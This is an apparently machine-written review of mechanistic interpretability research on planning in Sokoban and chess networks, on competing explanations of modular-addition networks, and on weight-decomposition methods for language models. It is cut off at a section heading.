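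*Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (2026) cites evidence that single past events can have an outsized influence on people's choices, and that choices also depend on broad features of the past, such as the range of rewards. Both findings suggest that human memory holds more than a running value for each option.

Accurate prediction also does not guarantee good parameter estimates, even within a single type of model. *Deep Learning Improves Parameter Estimation in Reinforcement Learning Models* compares two ways of fitting standard learning models to ten data sets. The two methods predicted choices about equally well but differed in the quality of their parameter estimates, so comparing predictions alone would not have shown which learning rates were better.

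Miller and colleagues describe their method as a way of generating hypotheses and say "there is no guarantee" that a recovered model matches the brain's mechanisms. They propose two tests that require more than choice data. First, if the brain keeps the same variables as the network, some signal in the brain should rise and fall with them. Second, if experimenters silence the neurons that carry such a signal on certain trials, the animal's choices should change as the network's do when that variable is set to zero on the same trials.

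In *Setting up for failure*, Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025) trained networks to reproduce the characteristic errors that people and animals make, not only the correct answers. The networks' internal activity then showed features that other researchers had already seen in recordings from macaque brains. Training had used only behaviour, so the match was not built in. However, the match was in general features, which a network with a different mechanism could share.

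## The planning procedure found in a Sokoban-playing network

Researchers can read and overwrite every activation in an artificial network, whereas neuroscientists can record only a small part of an animal's brain while it makes a choice. One network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban has become a test case for this access because it plays as if it plans ahead. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets on a small grid. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

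### Signs of planning in the network's play

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network on Sokoban with a reward of 10 points for solving a level, 1 point for each box on a target, and a small penalty for every step. "Model-free" here means that the network had no built-in game rules or search procedure.

The network's memory has three layers of 32 channels each, and each channel is a grid of activations with one value per square of the board. Filters update the channels. Each filter applies the same 3 × 3 block of weights at every square, computing the square's new value from the old values on that square and its eight neighbours. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, and each pass is called a tick.

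After a billion training steps, Guez and colleagues' network solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty, compared with 84% for I2A, a network with a built-in procedure for simulating future moves. Guez and colleagues had trained their network on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. When they made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, the extra computation raised its success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%.

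*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) tracked the same benefit from extra time in another network of this design. The benefit appeared within 70 million training steps. It then grew on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network no longer needed the extra time for those.

Guez and colleagues chose to judge planning by behaviour. They asked whether a definition should exclude a network that imitated a planner almost perfectly. But extra time would help any network that had not finished its computation, so a benefit from extra time does not by itself show that the network is planning.

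### Reading the plan from the activations

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set a stricter standard. For them, a network plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained their own network of the same design, which solved 97.3% of new levels, and looked for two pieces of information about each square:

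- the direction from which the player will next step onto it, or "never"
- the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, or "never"

Bush and colleagues looked for information about future moves in the network's activations using linear probes, simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of activations for each possible answer and choose the answer with the largest sum. Each probe received only the 32 activations at one square in one layer. With five possible answers, it had 160 weights, too few to work out a plan by itself. Probes trained on the board itself did far worse, so the information was already in the network's activations. Adding the activations of neighbouring squares hardly helped, so each square's activations hold the plan for that square.

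They also tested whether the network instead stores a list of moves such as "left, left, up". Probes with 10,240 weights, which took a whole layer as input, predicted the move several steps ahead only modestly better than probes given the board. The plan is more like a map marked with directions than a list of moves.

The decoded arrows change from tick to tick. Routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets until they meet, and several routes can grow at once. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route, the network formed a new route around it. When removing a wall opened a shorter route, the network switched to it in only some levels. The network drew routes between boxes and targets even when the board had no player.

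These examples are suggestive, but the researchers picked them and built the levels by hand. A test with corridors gives firmer evidence. The player starts beside a box that it could push straight onto a target, but the target lies in the only entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns a point and makes the level unsolvable. If the network searches backward from the far end, it should need more time for longer corridors. It did:

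| Length of corridor | Thinking steps needed to solve at least half of the levels |
| --- | --- |
| 2 squares | 0 |
| 6 squares | 1 |
| 10 squares | 2 |
| 14 squares | 3 |

A collection of rules that react to the look of the board would not obviously produce this pattern.

### Writing in a different plan

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues tested whether the network uses the plan by overwriting it. Each probe has 32 weights for each answer, and adding the weights for "left" to a square's activations makes them look more like those of a square with a planned move to the left.

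They used levels with a short route and a long route, where the network normally takes the short one. They added "never" to the squares of the short route at every step, and added the correct direction to the first square of the long route. An attempt counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with lists from untrained probes.

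| Route changed | Layer | Success with the probe's lists | Success with untrained lists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Player's route | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Player's route | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Player's route | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Box's route | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Box's route | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The untrained lists worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between lists (by more than 30 percentage points for the player's route). Disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to push the network onto the long one. The effect on a box's route in the third layer is much more convincing. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, they wrote a direction on only one square of the long route, and the network also filled in the rest.

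### How the weights build a path

The probes show that the network has a plan but not how it makes one. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the process to the weights of the network from the 2024 work. They did not need probes, because individual channels, which they call path channels, already represent directions. In a "push right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means that a box on that square will later move right.

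The network builds and uses a path as follows:

1. **Starting.** Filters that read the board switch on a few squares of the path channels beside each box and each target.
2. **Extending.** Other filters copy a high value one square further along the channel's direction. One version works forward from boxes, and another works backward from targets.
3. **Turning.** Weaker filters pass the value into the channel for a different direction. Because they are weaker, a path usually goes straight on until something blocks it.
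4. **Stopping.** Walls, boxes and targets add negative values, which cancel the extension that would otherwise spill past them.
5. **Backing up.** The extension filters copy negative values too. A negative value at a wall therefore spreads back along the path and erases it, until another direction can take over at an earlier turning.
6. **Choosing.** Where two directions compete for the same square, each channel reduces the other, and the stronger one soon suppresses the weaker.
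7. **Moving.** The box's path passes into channels for the player's own path, and from there into channels that hold only the next move.

Suppose a box is on square 1 of a row and a target is on square 9. The box needs a push to the right from each of squares 1 to 8. The forward path starts at square 1 and the backward path at square 8. If each application of the filters extends both paths by one square, then after three applications the forward path covers squares 1 to 4 and the backward path covers squares 5 to 8, which completes the path. Working forward alone would take seven applications.

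Some squares need two plans because two boxes will cross them in different directions. The network has short-term channels for roughly the next ten moves and long-term channels for later ones. The long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over, and then its value moves to the short-term channel.

### Testing the account

Taufeeque and colleagues overwrote channels during 10,000 moves and counted how often the network made the different move they intended:

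| What they overwrote | Success |
| --- | --- |
| Next-move channels covering the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-move channels at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box-path channels | 86.3% |
| Box paths, using earlier probes | 82.5% |
| Player-path channels | 53.2% |
| Player paths, using earlier probes | 20.7% |

The top two scores are the least informative because those channels come immediately before the network's choice of move. The player-path channels score lower because they matter only when the player is not pushing a box, and the test also included moves that push one. For boxes, reading channels directly was only slightly better than using probes, but for the player it was much better. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

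To test the backing-up step, the researchers took cases in which a path faded next to a negative value and made that value positive. The path then stayed in place in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. In one level, this change led the network to plan a route through a wall. They tested the choosing step on a single level with two equally good routes. Normally one route suppressed the other, but when the researchers removed the filters connecting the two directions, both stayed active.

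The account also explains why the network, which learned on boards of 10 × 10 squares, fails on some much larger ones. The values fade as a path gets longer. For example, if each application passed on 0.9 of the value, only about 0.2 would remain after 15 squares. Multiplying the filters by 1.2 is a possible repair, because it would raise the 0.9 to 1.08 and the value would no longer fade.

Taufeeque and colleagues applied this factor to the real filters that update the network's memory. The network then solved a winding level at sizes up to 25 × 25, where it had previously failed above 15 × 15, and another level at 40 × 40. With a factor of 1.4, it got stuck in a loop on the 40 × 40 board and could no longer back out of wrong paths, although the paper's main text gives 1.4 as the successful factor. On these larger boards, they had to replace the network's final stage with a small classifier,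 which matched the network's choice of move only 77.9% of the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the path-building filters, but it does not test the whole network.

### How much of the network the account covers

Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by hand:

| Meaning | Channels |
| --- | --- |
| Future pushes of boxes in one direction | 20 |
| Future steps of the player in one direction | 10 |
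| Several directions combined | 29 |
| The next move | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the player | 8 |
| No meaning found | 21 |

To see which channels carry the plan, the researchers erased a channel's stored value at each step and recomputed it from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels (the first three rows) cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. The cut was 10.5% for the other 37 channels and 41.3% for 37 path channels chosen at random. Most of the long-term plan is in the path channels, as the account predicts, but the loss from erasing the others is not negligible.

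The labels describe the channels less precisely than the table suggests. The researchers tried to predict each channel's activations from the board and the moves that followed. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.66 for box-path channels, 0.48 for channels that combine directions and 0.40 for the unlabelled ones. They regard these figures as lower limits because the prediction method was crude. Predictions from the board alone gave correlations below 0.2, so even the unlabelled channels seem to contain information about future moves.

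They found the same kinds of channels and extension filters in four more networks that they trained separately, but all the networks had the same design, which suits a game played on a grid. Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of a similar procedure in a network without memory, and weaker hints in a network that plays a version of Pac-Man.

An independent replication would help more. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists the findings of Bush and colleagues, including that the network searches from both ends, among the results for AI research agents to rediscover. Agents that already know the original work would add little, because they would know where to look.

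### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with an explicit search through future moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without the search. The network receives one position and gives a probability for each legal move. From 900,000 chess puzzles, they kept 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not, because these were most likely to require look-ahead.

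Like the Sokoban network, this one keeps separate activations for each square. Jenner and colleagues replaced the activations of one square with those from a slightly altered position. When they replaced the tenth-layer activations of the square where the player's second move would land, the probability of the correct move typically dropped by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%. Replacing the activations of any other square had a much smaller effect, except for the altered square and the square where the first move lands.

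One connection often carries information from the square of a later move back to the square of the immediate one. Setting this single number to zero greatly reduced the probability of the correct move in more than 10% of puzzles. In puzzles with a single best line, a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

This is good evidence that the chess network uses information about later moves, but it is much less complete than the step-by-step account for Sokoban. It is also weak evidence about ordinary positions, because the puzzles were specially selected. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found information about positions up to seven moves ahead and signs that the network considers several lines of play, but both depended strongly on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles whose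 solution the network seems to find and then drop, and argues that learned habits override the look-ahead, so a network can contain a look-ahead procedure that doesn't determine its move.

### Whether "it plans" describes a mechanism

A network can also write out a plan that does not guide its moves. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) studied a language model that explains its moves on a three-by-three board of Xs and Os. In one case the model chose an optimal move, but its explanation described two Os and one empty square when the board had one O and six empty squares. The paper concludes that the model probably reacts to features of its input and does not search. Because the written explanation is unreliable here, only examining the inside of the network can settle whether it searches.

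Researchers have looked inside the Sokoban network, and "it plans" is more than a convenient description of its behavior. Changing the sign of a number at a wall makes the network plan a route through the wall, and strengthening one set of filters lets it solve larger boards. There would be no reason to expect these effects in a network that only behaved as if it planned.

But the label can also suggest too much. Although every step reduces the network's reward, nothing in the procedure appears to compare the lengths of routes to find the shortest. The network usually takes short routes because they usually connect first. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by giving the network a starting memory with two unfinished routes from a box to a target, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each missing its last two squares. The network completed both and took the longer one. When the longer route was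 missing three squares instead of two, it took the shorter one.

This also bears on their claim that the network is a "mesa-optimizer", a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. It does search for routes that connect boxes to targets. But what it compares is the strength of activations, which only loosely tracks the reward it earned in training, so the claim depends on how much "pursuing a goal" requires. (A maze-solving network with competing goals, covered in a later section, raises the same question.)

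The biggest gap is in explaining how the network orders its moves. Sokoban is hard partly because one box can block another, or block the player's way to it. Bush and colleagues show cases where the network avoids such traps, but Taufeeque and colleagues cannot explain how it decides when to switch from one box to another. They also report that moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. There is strong evidence for a mechanism that finds a box's route, but much weaker evidence for one that evaluates a whole solution, which Bush and colleagues' definition of planning requires.

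One way to close this gap would be to write a program with only the seven steps above and run it on the same levels. If the program failed on the same levels as the network and made the same wrong pushes, the seven steps would describe most of what the network does. The hardest test would be levels where every route is clear and only the order of the boxes matters, because the seven steps include no rule for choosing which box to push first.

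## Rival explanations of networks that do modular addition

The account of the Sokoban network has gaps partly because the game is complicated. Modular addition is much simpler, so a complete account of a network that does it seems possible, and researchers have come close to one. But they have also given different explanations of very similar networks, all of which add correctly.

Modular addition is addition that wraps round, as on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. Modulo 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6, so 3 + 5 gives 1 instead of 8.

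### A network that adds angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, to add modulo 113. The network converts each input number into a list of 128 values, called its embedding. An attention layer then combines the embeddings of the two inputs, and a layer of 512 ReLU units processes the result. The last set of weights turns the units' outputs into a score for each of the 113 possible answers, and the network gives the answer with the highest score.

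Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network adds angles, in four steps:

1. It places a and b on a circle. The embeddings hold cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k, called the frequency, is the number of laps that the numbers 0 to 112 make round the circle.
2. It adds the two angles, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching formula for the sine. The attention layer and the ReLU units do this together.
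3. It compares the total with each possible answer c by computing cos(w(a + b − c)). This is largest when a + b − c is 0 or a multiple of 113, so that the angle is a whole number of turns.
4. It repeats this for several frequencies and adds up the scores.

Modulo 7 and with k = 1, each number is one seventh of a turn (about 51°) further round than the last. So 3 is at 154° and 5 is at 257°. Their total, 411°, is one full turn plus 51°, which is the position of 1. The scores for 3 + 5 are:

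| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores highest, but its lead is only 0.38. With three frequencies the lead is 3.5, because the wrong answers that score well at one frequency score badly at another. Modulo 113, a single frequency would give a lead of only about 0.0015, so using several helps the network separate the right answer from the wrong ones.

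### The evidence for the angle-adding account

Nanda and colleagues decomposed the network's weights into waves of different frequencies. Only six frequencies were sizeable in the embedding weights, and the later layers used five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The weights between the ReLU units and the scores were almost entirely a mixture of ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, and the remainder was less than 0.55% of the weights' size.

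The activations also fitted the predictions. Each of the ten waves corresponds to one combination of the units' activations, which should equal cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)), and that function explained 93% to 98% of the variation in each combination. Of the 512 units, 433 mostly followed a single frequency. The formula in step 4 explained 95% of the variation in the final scores.

The ablations are the strongest evidence. The table shows the network's average −ln(p) for the right answer, the same score used for the models of animal choice. Lower is better, and guessing scores 4.73.

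| Change to the network | Score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 units' activations with fitted waves | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the final scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten combinations of activations | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten combinations of activations | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies also made the network noticeably worse, so the network needs what the account includes and can do without the rest. Two of the simplified versions did slightly better than the original, as Towell and Shavlik's rules sometimes did, so the account leaves out a little of what the network does, though the differences here are tiny.

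The account also explained a puzzle about training. The network trained on only 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and soon memorised them, but it got most of the others wrong until about round 10,000. Its accuracy on those then jumped to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call "grokking". Nanda and colleagues tested the network during training using only the five frequencies, and found that its performance began improving thousands of rounds before the jump. The jump came when training, which penalised large weights, removed the memorised answers. Researchers with a translation that only matched the finished network's outputs would have had no reason to look for those frequencies earlier in training.

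### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this algorithm the Clock and asked whether similar networks always learn it. The attention layer makes it possible for step 2 to multiply a value that depends on a by one that depends on b. They therefore trained one network with ordinary attention and another whose attention always gave both inputs equal weight. Both learned to add perfectly modulo 59.

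The network with constant attention used a different procedure, called the Pizza algorithm. It places a and b on a circle as before, but then takes the midpoint between them. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre at half the angle of a + b, and can be on either side of the centre. The ReLU units double this angle to get the angle of a + b, and the last weights compare the result with each answer. The name comes from the slices of the circle that belong to different answers. Doubling the angle needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

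The two algorithms produce different scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. Modulo 7 with frequency k = 1, the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for every pair that adds up to 1. The Pizza gives it 1 for 4 + 4, 0.90 for 0 + 1, 0.62 for 3 + 5 and 0.22 for 2 + 6, because 2 and 6 are nearly opposite each other on the circle. At k = 2 the score for 2 + 6 is 0.90, so using several frequencies can make up for low scores at one of them.

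This gave Zhong and colleagues something to measure:

| Measurement | Ordinary attention | Constant attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How little the right answer's score depends on a − b (0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| How alike the scores' responses to small changes in the two embeddings are (at most 100%) | 33% | 99% |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles left in the embeddings | 100% | 91% |

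The Pizza formula predicts low, high and imperfect values in these three rows, and the constant-attention network showed this pattern. That network also stored three extra circles on which nearly opposite pairs lie close together, and it got every sum right when using all six circles.

For the same network, the Clock formula explained about 75% of the variation in the scores that each circle produced, and the Pizza formula about 99%. If Zhong and colleagues had tried only the Clock, 75% might have looked like a reasonable fit for an imperfect network. A good fit is much stronger evidence for an explanation when a rival has been tested in the same way.

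They then trained many networks with attention set between constant and ordinary. As the attention setting became more flexible, the algorithm the networks learned changed fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock. In wider networks the change came at a more flexible setting, perhaps because they can do more with their ReLU units. Some networks near the boundary may run both algorithms at once on different circles.

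Neither algorithm covers most of the networks, though. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clean circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% among networks with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions. Zhong and colleagues did not work out how these networks add.

The Pizza account's claim that the ReLU layer doubles the angle also has weaker support than the rest. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues checked this step by listing the layer's outputs for every input, without explaining how the layer doubles the angle. They did offer a possible method based on the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. This is rough, giving 0.60 instead of 0.77 at t = 20°, and they report that the trained networks use a more complicated version.

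### One description for both algorithms

Some researchers think these differences are superficial. Chughtai and colleagues proposed an early common account of how networks do modular addition and reorder lists. Stander and colleagues later examined networks trained on list reordering under identical conditions and found a different mechanism. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) recount this history in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* and propose a new common account based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

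The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 91 = 7 × 13, so 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows down the possible answers, and only 10 fits both.

The exact method doesn't work for a prime such as 7 or 113, which has no smaller factors except 1, but waves can narrow down the answers in much the same way. In the table for 3 + 5, the answers with positive scores are 0, 1 and 2 at k = 1, and 1, 4 and 5 at k = 2. Only 1 is on both lists. McCracken and colleagues call each list an "approximate coset" and argue that the Clock, the Pizza and networks without attention all combine such lists.

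Their evidence comes from many networks with one to four layers. They fitted simple waves to the sum that each first-layer unit computes before the ReLU, and in most settings they could replace the units with these fits without losing accuracy. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to learn frequencies that give exact remainders.

The account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If a network draws m frequencies at random, then with probability at least ρ the right answer leads every wrong one by more than the fraction δ of its own score, provided that

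m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, a 90% chance of a lead of one tenth takes six frequencies, and for n = 1,130 it takes eight. Nanda and colleagues' network used five. Across a wide range of moduli, the number of frequencies that trained networks used did grow roughly with the logarithm of n. One exception is that networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learn all n/2 or so frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found that adding either embeddings or depth cuts the number to a handful, but they do not know why.

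The two sides measured different things, and both can be right. Zhong and colleagues measured how scores depend on a − b, and the common account doesn't rule out the difference they found. McCracken and colleagues compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that search a network of links in the same order but store their lists differently. Their account predicts the number of frequencies, which neither the Clock nor the Pizza formula does. Only the formulas predict which sums a network will get wrong after someone removes most of its circles.

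I think their evidence does not fully support the word "universally" in their claim. In the deeper layers of transformers, simple waves did not fit well enough, so they had to add terms of the kind the Clock uses. A common description is easier for new networks to fit when it leaves more open.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

For modular addition, researchers compared two or three explanations that people had thought of. Méloux and colleagues instead listed every explanation of certain kinds for networks small enough to search completely. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units and computes "exactly one of A and B". There are many ways to do this with simple logical steps, for example:

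- "A or B" and not "A and B"
- "A and not B" or "B and not A"

They tested two common ways of explaining a network. One is to find a circuit that gives the right outputs when run alone, and then assign a logical step to each of its units. The 85 perfect circuits from the first section averaged 536 consistent assignments each, for a total of 45,543.

The other way starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for units that hold its intermediate results. To test whether a unit holds "A and B", a researcher runs the network with both inputs on and records the unit's activation, then runs it with only A on and overwrites the unit with the recorded value. If the unit holds "A and B", the network should output 0, as the algorithm does when "A and B" is switched to true. Interchange accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. Méloux and colleagues tried only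 two algorithms but found 159 ways to match them to the network with perfect interchange accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit method and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm method. No network had only one circuit explanation, even though the search skipped the larger circuits. Training a network on more logical tasks at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left fewer spare units. A larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s also had many explanations, with 3,209 valid circuits in its small final part alone.

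These counts partly reflect how lenient the circuit test is. It deletes everything outside a circuit and checks that the circuit still works, so it finds parts that could do the job alone, whether or not the network relies on them. A network with two copies of the same mechanism would have at least two perfect circuits. Nanda and colleagues also removed the five frequencies and saw the network fail, which rules out such copies. Méloux and colleagues suggest a similar requirement, that an explanation must justify what it leaves out. Adversarial ablation, which the next section covers, is a stricter test of the same kind.

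### When any algorithm fits

Interchange tests are stricter because they compare the inside of a network with the steps of an algorithm. But one algorithm step may correspond to a pattern across many units, so researchers first apply a function, called an alignment map, that rearranges the activations into separate variables. They then swap one variable and convert the result back into activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if this map can be as complicated as we like, the test excludes almost nothing. Their proof has five premises:

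1. Someone could list the possible inputs one by one. This holds for text and for digital images.
2. No two inputs produce identical activations in any layer, so every layer still contains all the information about the input. They show that this is almost certain for transformers with random weights, ignoring rounding.
3. For every layer and every possible output, some set of activations in that layer produces that output. This can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice.
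4. The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network gives the right answers for the task.

It follows that any algorithm for the task matches the network perfectly when the swapped values come from real inputs. Roughly, the second premise means that the activations determine the input, so the map can compute the value of each step in the algorithm from them. The third ensures that, after any swap, some activations produce the same output as the algorithm, and the map can select them. The fifth covers the case with no swap.

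Given the premises, someone could therefore match a modular-addition network to an algorithm that computes the ordinary sum and then subtracts 113 if the sum is 113 or more. A Clock network may treat 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 almost identically after step 2, but a complicated enough map could use tiny remaining differences that don't affect the network's answers.

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether a computer could find such maps. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The algorithm checks the order of the names and picks one. With a flexible map, the algorithm perfectly matched language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. It also matched small trained models that cannot do the task, though less accurately. The fifth premise is therefore unnecessary in practice, at least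 here.

The experiments supported the word "any" less strongly than the proof did. On a simpler task, comparing two pairs of items, one proposed algorithm reached only about 50% interchange accuracy with every map, no better than guessing. Sutter and colleagues think their flexible map was too small to find the match.

### Narrowing the choice

One response is to restrict the maps, usually to linear ones, which can rotate the activations but not bend them. In a language model with 410 million weights, flexible maps matched the names algorithm at every stage of training, but linear maps came close only as the model learned the task, as a useful test should. Sutter and colleagues find this argument intuitively persuasive but say they cannot justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

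The restriction is safe only if networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small recurrent networks that clearly do not, but says that nobody has found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, though some variables in these models need several dimensions. The angle-adding account is consistent with linear storage, since a circle needs only two directions for each frequency.

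Preferring the simplest explanation requires deciding how much accuracy to give up for simplicity, and nobody has a principled way to do that. Researchers met the same problem earlier with probes, which can memorise answers if they are too powerful, and did not settle it. Méloux and colleagues add that it would be odd to dismiss a completely different explanation because it uses one more unit, and in their experiments simplicity did not single out one explanation. The Clock formula is simpler than the Pizza formula, but it is wrong about the constant-attention network.

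Requiring an explanation to hold on new cases is more promising. When Sutter and colleagues tested their flexible maps on sentences with names that had not appeared in training, interchange accuracy was low, so the maps had partly memorised the names. The maps did generalise to other new test data, and the researchers don't know why. Small tasks also have few inputs to test. "Exactly one of A and B" has only four, and all 85 circuits get them right. Explanations of such tasks have to be tested on what they predict about altered networks, as when Zhong and colleagues removed circles from the embeddings and checked which sums failed.

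Finally, researchers can accept more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues point to classical mechanics, where two formulations describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. They also cite a dispute in which critics argued that interchange tests can activate pathways a network does not normally use. Defenders replied that the explanation still let people predict and control the network, which may be all some users need.

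Several explanations may also be correct because a network does several things. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits from different variants of one language task overlapped little and often failed on each other's examples. Its method therefore groups examples that the model seems to process alike and looks for one circuit per group. The paper treats these groups as hypotheses to test, since a different grouping could give different circuits.

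Accepting several explanations is reasonable when they answer different questions, as the Pizza formula and the common account of modular addition do. It is much less reasonable when they give different predictions of what the network will do after a particular change, because someone can make the change and test the predictions.

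## A language model's weights split into separate components

Nanda and colleagues worked out the angle-adding algorithm largely by hand, in a network that had only one task. A language model uses the same weights for a huge number of tasks, and nobody has a list of those tasks. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) describe a method that automatically splits a model's weights into components. They applied it to a small language model with four layers and 67 million weights, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The method uses a much harsher ablation test than the lenient one that dozens of circuits passed in Méloux and colleagues' study.

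### Features in activations and parts of the weights

Most recent work on the internals of language models breaks up activations rather than weights. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A transcoder learns to imitate one of the model's layers, producing the layer's output from its input, also through a few active features.

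Features describe the information in a model but not the weights that produce or use it. For example, a layer might turn two inputs into x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. If one input is 1 and the other is 0 each time, the output is always (1, 1) or (1, −1). A sparse autoencoder would find these two patterns whatever computation produced them.

Transcoders do model the computation, but Bushnaq and colleagues object that a transcoder is much wider than the layer it replaces, so it can compute things the layer could not. Given more features, transcoders tend to replace one broad feature with several narrow ones, and in the extreme a transcoder could store a separate feature for every training example. Features also don't show which weights to change to alter the model's behaviour.

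Attention layers, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, are another problem. Each has several "heads" working in parallel, and some computations are spread over several heads. Methods based on activations have handled these computations badly.

### Four demands on the components

Bushnaq and colleagues look for components that meet four demands:

1. The components add up to the model's weights.
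2. Any one input needs as few of them as possible.
3. The components that an input doesn't need can be removed, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.
4. Each component is as simple as possible.

To meet the demand about adding up, they write each matrix (grid) of weights W as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term uvᵀ is a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind. It outputs the pattern u, scaled by how strongly the pattern v is present in the input. Δ is the remainder, which training pushes towards zero. The researchers call the terms subcomponents because one mechanism may need several. They rarely had to group them, so "component" here means a single term.

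The tiny layer above has the weights W = [[1, 1], [1, −1]], with rows separated by brackets. We can split W into its columns or its rows:

| Split | One component | The other component |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By columns | [[1, 0], [1, 0]] | [[0, 1], [0, −1]] |
| By rows | [[1, 1], [0, 0]] | [[0, 0], [1, −1]] |

Both splits add up to W, and all four components have rank one, but the splits differ in how many components an input needs. For the input (1, 0), W gives (1, 1). In the column split, one component gives (1, 1) and the other gives (0, 0), so one is enough. In the row split, the components give (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the layer needs both. The input (0, 1) also needs one component in the column split and two in the row split, so the method prefers the column split.

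The choice between the row split and the column split depends on the inputs as well as the weights. If the inputs were always (1, 1) or (1, −1), the outputs would be (2, 0) or (0, 2), so each input would need only one row component but both column components. A decomposition therefore describes a network together with the data it usually receives.

A rank-one component can still do more than one job. If two unrelated jobs write the same pattern u and read the patterns v and v′, their sum u(v + v′)ᵀ is also a rank-one matrix. Training therefore includes a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of tokens on which the model needs a component. In a batch of 512 tokens, one component needed on 256 of them adds a penalty of about 2,049, while two components needed on 128 each add about 1,795 together. The penalty therefore favors splitting a component that does two jobs on different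 tokens.

### Random and adversarial ablation

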